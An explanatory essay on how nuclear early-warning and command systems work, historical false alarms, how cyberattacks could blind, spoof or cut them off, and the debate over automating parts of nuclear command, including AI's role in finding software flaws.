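# Cyber threats to nuclear warning and command systems, and the argument over automating them

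## How nuclear warning and command systems work and which parts can be automated

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and pass orders to its nuclear forces. Early warning is the part that detects and assesses missile launches, chiefly with infrared satellites and ground radars. It has used computers almost from the start. In the late 1950s the United States used SAGE to connect its warning stations to the centres that controlled its interceptors. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts SAGE among the first computer networks.

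Because these systems depend on computers, an attacker who broke in might blind the warning system, feed it false signs of an attack, or cut leaders off from their forces. Some strategists conclude that machines should do more of the work, and the strongest version of this view would have them launch the retaliation. Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same weakness, because every automated part gives an intruder another way in.

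### From the satellite to the launch crew

The United States has disclosed more about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than any other nuclear power, so this section uses the American system as its example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, it consists of an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. The military holds the whole system to what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement: an order from the president must always get through, whatever the damage, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without one. These demands conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also stop an authorised one.

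The first sign of a missile attack would be heat from the rocket motors. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System carry sensors that detect the plume of a large motor almost as soon as it lights. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations process the data and send it at once to three places: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning organisation in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

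Much of the work at this stage is telling missiles from other hot or bright things. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy of STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning, which divides the work into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using the launch's location and heading to judge whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means getting the result to the command centres, by computer link or by voice. According to the instruction, STRATCOM can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero. Making the system less sensitive reduces false reports but causes it to miss launches.

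How many false reports to accept in exchange for speed is a matter of policy. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders have chosen speed and accept more false reports. For a strategic attack on the homeland, the instruction demands "unambiguous" warning. It repeats that word so often that Hayes calls the underlying assumption "likely often misleading if not delusional".

Next, ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts would pick up an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. These five sites have a range of about 3,000 miles. Meanwhile, the warning teams give their commanders a first statement of how confident they are that an attack is under way, and more people begin to join a telephone conference. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, described it to Knight-Boyle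 as a "graduated set of activities" that starts at the bottom and brings in steadily more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes an older version of this ladder with three rungs. Duty officers held a missile display conference over any odd signal. A threat assessment conference added people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,850 display conferences, nearly all of them routine. Only four, about one in a thousand, led to a threat assessment conference.

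If the president wants to discuss striking back, the conference becomes a formal decision conference. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's agreement. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one, ask STRATCOM to build a small new one, or wait. To give an order, he proves his identity by reading out a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message, which it can send within a minute. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long.

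Launch crews compare codes in the message with codes in their own safes. A squadron of fifty silo-based ICBMs has five crews of two officers each, and each crew "votes" by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. The missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, while a submarine would need about fifteen minutes to launch its own. No one can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight. If an attack destroys the fixed command centres, aircraft take over their work, and one type, the E-6B, can launch the silo missiles itself on the president's order.

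### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The United States checks its satellites against its radars before anyone declares high confidence in an attack. The military calls this dual phenomenology, meaning the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects the echo from a solid object. Sunlight may look like a rocket plume to the satellite, but it returns no radar echo. A dead rocket body falling out of orbit returns a strong echo but has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. In October 1979, one such object led a radar at Mount Hebo to generate a false launch and impact report. Two infrared satellites viewing the same plume from different angles give a better position and track, but they do not provide the same protection against false alarms, because anything that looks like a plume to one may also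 look like a plume to the other.

Some invented figures show how the rule helps and where it stops working. Suppose the satellites produced a convincing false picture of an attack on one day in a thousand, and the radars did the same. If the causes are unrelated, both will err on the same day only once in a million days. But suppose the data from both then passes through one computer, which shows a false attack on both channels on one day in ten thousand. The chance of a false agreement on any given day is now about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than before. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared computer, so making the sensors more accurate would hardly help. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single fault or intrusion defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

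The check also takes time, because the radars detect the missiles minutes after the satellites do. It governs how officers assess a warning but does not bind the president, who, as Knight-Boyle notes, could decide to launch before the radars detected anything.

### Silos and the pressure to launch under attack

Why would a president do that? The usual answer is the silos. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Bombers can take off on a mere suspicion and come back. Submarines at sea are hard to find. A silo is a fixed target, and the only way to save the missile inside from an incoming warhead is to fire it, which is irrevocable. Launch under attack means doing so after warning of an attack and before the attacking warheads land. Once detection, assessment and the mechanics of launch have used up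 their share, analysts estimate, according to a companion paper from the Congressional Research Service, that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. (How many of those minutes a machine could give back is a question for later.)

Knight-Boyle quotes William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and his co-author Tom Collina, who regard American policy as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Defenders of the option to launch under attack reply that the president does not have to use it and can wait for better information. They argue that a president today would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that an adversary has less reason to strike if it cannot count on hitting the missiles before they leave their silos.

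The defenders are right that the choice is open, and submarines let a state wait without losing the weapons it needs to retaliate. But by waiting, it risks losing the means of giving orders. Hart and Goldwater assumed that submarine missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts soon after the first detection, leaving the country dependent on whatever had got into the air. A state could therefore keep hundreds of warheads safe at sea and still have reason to fear that no order would reach them. That fear motivates proposals to automate retaliation much more than the vulnerability of silos does.

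### Four levels of automation

"Automating nuclear command" can mean anything from better filtering of sunlight from sensor data to a machine that starts a war. The argument is easier to follow if we distinguish four arrangements.

| Level | What happens | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated sensing | Software detects launches, computes tracks and sends out warnings | Deciding whether the warning is real |
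| Decision support | Software sorts, fuses or summarises information, or suggests options | Judging the summary and choosing |
| Predelegation | Leaders authorise lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions | Everything, but further down the chain of command |
| Automatic launch | A system orders nuclear use when its set conditions are met | Setting the conditions beforehand |

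Predelegation is included here, although no machine decides anything, because it is the human alternative to automatic launch. Both address what happens if the president is dead or out of reach.

All states with missile-warning networks have long used automated sensing. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based American software that identifies a missile's launch and trajectory and passes this information to human operators for validation. Programmers write the rules explicitly, so the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can trace why. Planners have historically preferred rule-based systems for that reason.

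Decision support exists too, at least in the United States, though its extent is harder to establish. NORAD uses a system called Pathfinder to fuse data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously, the data stayed in separate systems and operators could not see the whole. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun, and cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the Department of Energy and its nuclear laboratories. This is weak support for their conclusion, because the laboratories look after warheads and do research, and testing a language model there is very different from using one to brief a general on incoming missiles. STRATCOM's stated ambitions are a better reason to expect more AI in NC3. Its commander in early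 2025, General Anthony Cotton, called AI central to modernising NC3 while insisting that humans keep the decision.

In the late 1950s President Eisenhower predelegated nuclear authority, allowing certain senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from him. According to Knight-Boyle, present American rules bar any official or commander from ordering a launch without express authorisation from the president. In a related practice, each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. In every country, people lower in the chain of command have authority over lesser steps, and need to have it. The head of the American bomber force could send crews to start their engines on an unconfirmed warning, and his duty controller did so in 1980.

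No government acknowledges having a fully automatic launch system. Russia's Perimeter system comes closest. The Soviet Union built it to send a launch order after its leaders had been killed, and analysts disagree about how much of the decision it leaves to people.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's underground centre in Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass missile raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Someone had accidentally let a test scenario into the live computer system. The staff at first saw nothing wrong with it, and the computers, as designed, automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

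The error came to light because some of those centres received data straight from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the White House and Pentagon papers that went to President Carter, recounts that officers at the bomber headquarters and in the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the two did not match. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no sign of an attack. A threat assessment conference concluded that the warning was false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then air-defence fighters had scrambled and the emergency airborne command post had taken off, though no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter that he found the episode reassuring on the whole, because people had been in a position to override the machine.

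At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at the bomber headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Within seconds, it showed 200. The staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. Six minutes into the alert, the same display showed 2,020 missiles as detected by the northern radars. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen, which had been blank, showed 200 missiles, and it later showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted about half an hour.

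Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that the officers on duty had reason to disbelieve the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would follow, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The false warning came from one faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and didn't show the false numbers, so the people best placed to spot the fault could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

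Engineers then installed an automatic check to stop the error from recurring. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared, the check failed to stop them, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Brown wrote to Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. NORAD later changed the filler format, added error-detecting codes, and gave its staff a display of their own outgoing messages. It also built a separate test site so that staff would no longer run exercises on the live system.

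Senators Hart and Goldwater were emphatic that the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. But Congress's auditors at GAO wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators seem right about American decision-making, since nobody ever called the president into a conference. However, starting engines on bomber bases also sends a signal to the other side, and an inquiry into NORAD's computers could not determine how Soviet officers would have interpreted it.

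The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a sensor error. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American ICBM and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds in the satellite's line of sight.

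Petrov had a harder task than the Americans, who could check a second channel that was working and showed no attack. His second channel, the radars, could not yet have helped him much, because missiles from the United States would not have come into their view for some minutes. He trusted his idea of what a real attack would look like over the screen, though he admitted afterwards that he had not been certain.

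People caught the error each time, and opponents of automation rely heavily on that record. But it includes no real attack, so we cannot tell from it how often the same scepticism would have led people to dismiss a true warning. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers busy looking for the source of stray data could have dealt with an attack that came just after it, and had no answer. Nobody designed these errors to be believed, either. A chip inserting 2s at random produces recognisably false data, which a competent intruder would try to avoid.

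### Other nuclear states

Russia's system resembles the American one in scale and age, with hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. According to Saltini and colleagues, China's is much simpler, so its engineers don't have to retrofit Cold War hardware and can install modern technology faster. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under bodies led by their prime ministers, and keep fewer command hubs, close to the political centres. This allows tight control but raises the concern that one well-placed strike, or one intrusion, could disable the whole system. Britain receives American warning data and hosts one of the American-built radars. Very little is public about Israel's or North Korea's systems.

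Much of the American system is secret as well. Brown told Carter in 1980 that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" about NORAD's computers and fix them with a minimum of publicity. STRATCOM's 2011 warning instruction became available only in 2018, with passages blacked out, after the Nautilus Institute requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Newer procedures may have replaced it. Hayes, who directs the institute, finds that many of the instruction's terms are unique to STRATCOM, so that the United States and its nuclear-armed adversaries lack a common vocabulary for discussing what counts as a warning.

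## How a cyberattack could blind, deceive or cut off these systems, and how likely it is to succeed

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were accidents. An intruder trying to cause one, or to block a real warning, could choose the moment and study beforehand what the officers on duty would believe. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) describes how that might happen. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. NTI had convened a study group of former officials, military leaders and nuclear specialists, who worked through four scenarios in June 2017: a false attack appears on the warning screens, communications fail in a crisis, an enemy hides malicious code in a weapon's components, and thieves take a bomb from a base whose security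 system has failed.

The theft scenario has little to do with warning or command. Its precedent comes from the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey and involved no hacking. Someone cut the power to Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stores nuclear bombs, and the authorities detained the base's Turkish commander. The other scenarios concern the warning systems, links and weapons themselves.

### What a leader would see

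| Effect | What the intruder does | What a leader would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Disables or degrades sensors or links so that a real launch goes unseen | A quiet screen, or a report that a sensor has failed | Ordinary breakdown |
| Spoofing | Creates false information that seems to come from a genuine source | Missiles on their way | Sensor error, or test data in the live system |
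| Cut communications | Blocks the links between leaders, forces or rival governments | No answer | Hardware failure |
| Tampered components | Alters a chip or its code before anyone installs it | Nothing, until the part misbehaves or engineers find the code | Manufacturing defect |

Blinding an opponent's warning systems would suit a state that planned to strike first. If the opponent's satellites and radars show nothing, its silo missiles will still be in the ground when the warheads land. Bombing a radar would give the attack away, but Acton (2020) points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a well-made cyber weapon might not, because the loss of data could look like a malfunction. An intruder can also replace the missing data with false, reassuring readings. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment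 plant, sent such readings to the plant's monitors while the machines failed.

Blinding a country's warning systems would take away its option to launch under attack, but submarines at sea don't need that option. The country would learn of the attack when the first warheads went off, and it would then retaliate unless the attacker had also cut its links to the submarines.

In NTI's spoofing scenario, screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles in the middle of the night, at a time of high tension with Russia. The president and his aides know the warning may be fake, but they cannot find out before they must either launch or risk losing a large part of the American nuclear force. An attacker might fake the warning by tampering with infrared sensors in the supply chain, or by inserting false alerts into the computers that pass warnings along. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider the scenario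 plausible because of the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. Those alarms prove that a false attack can appear on the screens, but not that an outsider could put one there.

To fake a convincing attack, an intruder would have to make the satellites report rocket plumes and, some minutes later, make the radars report objects that matched the plumes in number, speed and heading. Command centres that receive data straight from the sensors would also have to see the same attack, since a mismatch of that sort exposed the 1979 error within a minute. Corrupting a computer that handles both satellite and radar data would avoid much of this work by deliberately causing a common-mode failure. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, warn that the two-sensor check can fail if an attacker has interfered with the communications behind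 it. Even if the interference fooled nobody, officers who discovered it would stop trusting the check.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a spoofed attack would most plausibly come from a non-state group or some other third party. They don't give a reason, but a state that faked an attack by its own missiles would presumably provoke a real one in return. They think a state would be more likely to use a cyberattack to hide a real attack. However, third parties with a motive to fake an attack mostly lack the means. Acton dismisses as absurd the Cold War fear that China would set the superpowers against each other, because even a bystander would suffer from the resulting war. He grants that a nihilistic terrorist group might want to detonate another country's weapons but finds it unclear whether such a group could get the tools, and the same doubt applies to faking a whole missile attack. A complete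 and deliberate fake is therefore probably the least likely of the four effects, though potentially the most destructive.

Cutting communications takes less skill. In NTI's scenario, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of American missiles. They know that hackers have been probing their systems for months, and when they frantically try to reach their American counterparts to ask whether the warning is real, the lines are dead. An intruder might also cut off a president from his generals, or launch crews from their missiles.

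In 2010, a computer hardware failure cut off communication with a squadron of 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming for 45 minutes. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that a cyberattack could have done the same. They may be right, but the incident shows only that the system can fail that way, and an outsider would still have to get in to cause the failure. Their better evidence that attackers can cut off communications is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which also knocked out the power company's customer phone lines, so that people could not get information about the blackout.

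An attacker who wanted to prevent retaliation would have to silence several networks at once, because the American military can send a launch order by landline, satellite and radio, from fixed or mobile posts. NTI's group found a forged launch order less credible than its other scenarios, though the risk may grow. According to Unal and Lewis, the US Navy requires a submarine that receives a launch order at an unexpected time to surface and validate it.

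An attacker must tamper with components years before the tampering becomes useful. A doctored chip might leak data while appearing to work normally, corrupt data, or simply stop. The target country's leader would notice nothing for years, and then might hear during a crisis that engineers had found hostile code in a missile or a satellite. He would not know whether others contained the same code. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer observe that a false but credible claim to have planted malware could do as much harm as real malware. A bluffer also has no access to lose, whereas an attacker who reveals a real intrusion usually loses access because the victim can then repair the flaw.

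The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, could not have quickly disproved a false claim that they had been hacked. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, the agency was still trying to list which of its systems might have cyber vulnerabilities, while its contractors were putting more digital equipment into the weapons and the factories.

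### Thirteen exposed areas

Chatham House researchers listed thirteen areas where a nuclear weapons system might be vulnerable to cyberattack. Four are communication links: between command centres, between allied command centres, from command stations to missiles and their launch platforms, and the telemetry that missiles send back. Five are types of data that a weapon needs to reach its target: targeting information loaded before launch, real-time targeting information from space (including satellite navigation), real-time targeting information from ground stations, weather data, and the position of the launch platform, such as a submarine. The other four are intelligence analysis centres, digital technology in transport, digital technology in laboratories and assembly plants, and autonomous robots within the strategic infrastructure.

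By a rough count, only three of the thirteen directly affect whether a leader receives a true warning: the intelligence centres and the two kinds of link between command centres. Most of the others affect whether the weapons would work afterwards, which matters for deterrence but would not mislead anyone in the ten minutes before a decision. The list is a guide to where to look and does not record where anyone has broken in.

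Unal and Lewis describe several ways an intruder might reach these systems. Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and hackers breached General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman in 2010 and mounted a significant attack on Lockheed Martin in 2011. Companies often keep a hidden way into their own software so that they can repair it later, and an attacker who finds it can use it too. A submerged submarine has no connection to outside networks, but when it is in dock for maintenance it can be attacked through infected test equipment. Other nuclear states may be more vulnerable. Investigators found that most of the parts recovered from a North Korean rocket launched in 2012 had come from Britain, the United States and South Korea.

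### What American testers found

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not count on its most important computer systems to keep working if a skilled and well-funded opponent attacked them. It found no technical approach to protect the Pentagon comprehensively, and called for immediate action to ensure that the nuclear deterrent could survive the worst attacks. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's formal statement of nuclear policy, acknowledged that adversaries were working hard on cyber weapons against networked systems, but stated that American NC3 "remains assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer agree with the board and argue that such an assurance can hold only for the day it is given.

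The two statements conflict less than that exchange suggests, because the board described Pentagon systems in general and the review described the best-protected ones. Neither statement came with published test results. The best public source for those is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviews tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. It found that nearly all the major programmes that reached operational testing had flaws an adversary could use to stop the weapons from carrying out their mission.

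Testers mostly needed only basic tools. One team of two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several looked up default passwords online, which worked because nobody had changed them after installing commercial software. One team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue, and another took over the operators' terminals and could watch what they saw in real time.

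How operators reacted is more relevant to nuclear warning than how the testers got in. One team worked unnoticed inside a system for several weeks. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed for no clear reason. A third set off the intrusion alarm, but the staff had stopped looking at it because it was always red. One programme had fixed one of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found in its system.

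Some officials told the auditors that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. The testing organisations answered that an enemy could spend months or years on an attack, while one of their teams had only 41 hours. Both arguments have some merit, but the testing organisations' is stronger, because they were imitating moderately skilled attackers and the worry with nuclear systems is about the most skilled ones.

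A more serious problem in applying these results to NC3 is that GAO did not name the systems, so nobody outside government can say whether any of them belonged to the nuclear command chain. GAO also warned that programmes may have repaired the flaws before the weapons entered service. Much of today's NC3 is old equipment with few outside connections, and it has little in common with the new weapons that were tested. The results are a better guide to its replacements, because those will come from the same procurement system.

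Pentagon weapons programmes still often move ahead before their cybersecurity has been checked. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, including new missile-warning satellites and the next silo-based missile. Most programmes on the fast track for rapid prototyping had not completed the cybersecurity assessments that Pentagon guidance recommended before their next stage, and did not plan to. The B-52 bomber, which carries both nuclear and conventional weapons, is getting a new radar and new engines. Both upgrades will go through cybersecurity tests only after production has begun, when flaws are harder to fix.

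The Pentagon has cut the office that checks such tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes. GAO reported in June 2026 that the cuts limit the breadth and depth of the office's oversight.

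### Why a working attack is hard to build

When NTI's report appeared in September 2018, nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. The closest case was press reports that the United States had interfered with North Korea's missiles and caused some tests to fail. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) lists attacks on nuclear development facilities, electric grids and advanced weapons technology, but still describes no confirmed attack on a nuclear command system. The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a good intrusion stays hidden and a government that finds one has reasons to keep quiet. It also means that estimates of how well such an attack would work rely on analogy.

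Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks it almost impossible to overstate how hard it is to gain remote access to NC3 and control it secretly. Lindsay argues that the balance shifts from attackers, who are often assumed to have the advantage, towards defenders when the target is complex and valuable, because its owners monitor it, hunt for spies and keep backups. An attacker must also tailor the malware to each target and cannot safely rehearse on the real one. Acton explains that missile engineers can fire a test missile, but an attacker who is caught testing a cyber weapon on its target loses the weapon. The attacker could use a simulation instead, but it would be only as good as their intelligence about the network.

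This is a strong reason for caution for a state considering a disarming first strike, because it would be risking its cities on code that had never run against the real system. Acton regards a "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command as fanciful, since the victim could work around the damage given time. He thinks the attacker would have a "pause button" at best, and probably something less effective, because the victim's communication systems would fail for different lengths of time. A pause may be enough, though, if the attacker's missiles are already in flight.

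Russian specialists disagree about how vulnerable their country's command system is to cyberattack. Acton quotes three, one of them a former general in Russia's missile forces, who hold that the strategic command system is isolated, highly protected and "in all probability, not vulnerable", except for the radio links to warning satellites. Another Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole command system. Isolation certainly helps, but Acton argues that it does not provide complete protection. Russia has reportedly created cyber defence units for its nuclear forces, which suggests that its military agrees with him.

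An attacker can get into a system through its radio antenna even if the system has no connection to the internet. Schneider considers radio attacks hard because the attacker usually has to be within range and break the encryption. Yet DOT&E reported that during fiscal 2023 relatively simple attacks through radio signals caused critical disruptions to missions. The published summary does not connect those disruptions to nuclear links, which have stronger protection, but it suggests that radio attacks are not far-fetched.

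### Dispersed sensors and exposed hubs

Schneider's contribution is to ask how the shape of a network affects what an attacker can do to it. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors or command posts, and the links between them. If it has many small nodes joined by many routes, it can keep working after losing many of those nodes. A network with a few big hubs is faster, cheaper and easier to control, but losing one hub may bring down the rest.

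Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any given target, and can blind the network by disabling either one hub or three separate sensors. The chance of success is one in ten for the hub and one in a thousand for the sensors, provided that each sensor needs its own method of attack. If all three run the same software from the same supplier, one method may work on all of them, and the chance rises back towards one in ten.

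Schneider combines this distinction with whether a network serves only nuclear forces or conventional ones too, and asks how each combination might lead to nuclear use. She expects the danger of deliberate use to be greatest when a network has a few large hubs and serves only nuclear forces. The attacker then knows exactly what it is hitting and can hope for large, lasting damage, which may tempt it to strike first. If conventional forces share those hubs, she considers inadvertent use the greater danger, because an enemy could attack a hub to win a conventional battle and the victim could conclude that its nuclear forces were the target.

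When nuclear and conventional forces share a network of many small nodes, losing any one node matters little, but the network becomes too complicated for anyone to predict how it will behave after an attack. Schneider associates this arrangement with accidental use, in which a nuclear weapon is used without any leader choosing to use it. A network of many small nodes reserved for nuclear forces resists attack best, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient, so few governments would want to pay for it.

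She believes that American warning has been moving from a few sensors to many dispersed ones. An attacker would need a separate way into each, and software that compares them can discard an occasional false reading. The data then flows into a small number of processing centres, which conventional forces share. Attacking a centre's electricity or cooling would probably cause only a short interruption, because it should have generators and manual backups. Getting in through its fibre-optic cables or encrypted satellite links would be very hard. She worries most about a subtler attack in which the intruder alters some of the data, so that the centre keeps running but operators no longer know what to believe. After discovering altered data a few times, they might distrust everything on their screens, including a true warning.

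Schneider's account of the hubs is persuasive, and the 1980 failure supports it, since the sensors worked perfectly while a faulty chip in the message equipment sent false attack warnings to command posts. Her argument about dispersed sensors fits missile warning less well. Many sensors feed NORAD's general picture, but only the infrared satellites and a handful of large radars are built to detect an intercontinental missile attack. She concedes in a footnote that her conclusion does not hold where few sensors can supply a given warning, and for now that includes missile attack, the most important warning. New constellations of missile-tracking satellites would bring the system closer to her description, if their makers avoid putting the same flaw in every satellite.

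These hypotheses come from network theory, and Schneider applies them to public descriptions of nuclear forces. No incident has tested them. If she and Lindsay are right about access, a capable state could more plausibly cause a short interruption or temporary confusion than a lasting shutdown. Even a short interruption could be dangerous at the wrong moment, because it could look like the start of a larger attack.

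### Entanglement and misread intrusions

A failed attack can still be dangerous, and so can an event that is only mistaken for an attack. Acton begins with entanglement, the use of the same satellites, links or command posts for both nuclear and conventional missions. The United States has several such systems for communications and early warning, and China and Russia may have them too. In a conventional war, each side would want to disable the other's communications and sensors early. If those also served nuclear forces, the victim would see its nuclear warning or command failing and could not reliably tell what the attacker intended.

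Countries might interpret an intrusion into these systems differently. China and Russia already fear that the United States could destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike, so either might feel pressure to use its weapons, or at least threaten to, while it still could. The United States is less afraid of being disarmed, but its missile defences depend on early-warning data, so it might interpret an intrusion into the warning system as preparation for a nuclear attack. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 expressly kept open the option of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

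Bombs and jammers can also cause this kind of misunderstanding, but Acton identifies three mistakes that are peculiar to cyber operations. First, the victim may mistake spying for an attack, because working out what malware does can take longer than the victim has in a crisis, and because a saboteur could use the same flaw as a spy. Second, malware may spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Third, the victim may blame the wrong country, since several states have reasons to be inside the same network.

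There is some evidence that each of these can happen. In the weapon tests that GAO reviewed, parts of some systems shut down when testers scanned them, which is about the mildest thing an intruder can do, and one test had to be stopped for safety reasons. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which was spreading indiscriminately across the internet, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and disabled a safety display for five hours. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that officials assumed Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

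Acton adds that a state might suspect a cyberattack when there is no intruder. If leaders believe an enemy can attack without leaving traces, then finding no traces won't reassure them, and in a crisis they may blame any failed component on sabotage. The operators in GAO's tests made the opposite mistake and took sabotage for routine failure. People would probably overlook an intrusion in peacetime and wrongly suspect one in a crisis.

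The main reply comes from research on how states have behaved. Schneider summarises studies of large numbers of cyber incidents, cyber operations in conventional wars, and surveys about imaginary attacks. None found that cyber operations make crises more violent, and in some cases they seemed to calm matters. Various authors suggest that the effects are often temporary, and that people react less emotionally to a hacked computer than to a bomb. But a state can wait when a website or power company goes down, and it may not think it can if it believes it is losing its nuclear command. The studies are evidence that a discovered intrusion is less likely to lead to escalation, but they are much weaker evidence about the rare case Acton has in mind, which few real incidents resemble.

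His route still seems more likely than a convincing fake attack or a successful disarming strike, because it only requires an intruder to be caught at the wrong time.

### AI and the discovery of software flaws

By 2026, AI models could find software flaws much faster than human specialists, and the people who maintain the software were struggling to keep up with repairs. Unal and Lewis predicted in 2018 that AI would strengthen cybersecurity but also add new risks to nuclear systems. How this affects NC3 depends on which part of an attack used to be hardest.

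AI models help attackers a great deal if finding a flaw was the hard part, but an attack on nuclear command also requires a way in, knowledge of how the network fits together, malware made for that particular system, and the ability to stay hidden until the time to strike. A model cannot search code that it does not have, and much of the software in the older parts of NC3 is not public and does not resemble public software. For these parts, access remains the main obstacle. Attackers gain more where nuclear systems depend on ordinary products. GAO noted that many weapon systems use commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. The contractors, power companies and telephone networks around them do too. Attackers can also combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which is simpler when minor flaws are easy to find.

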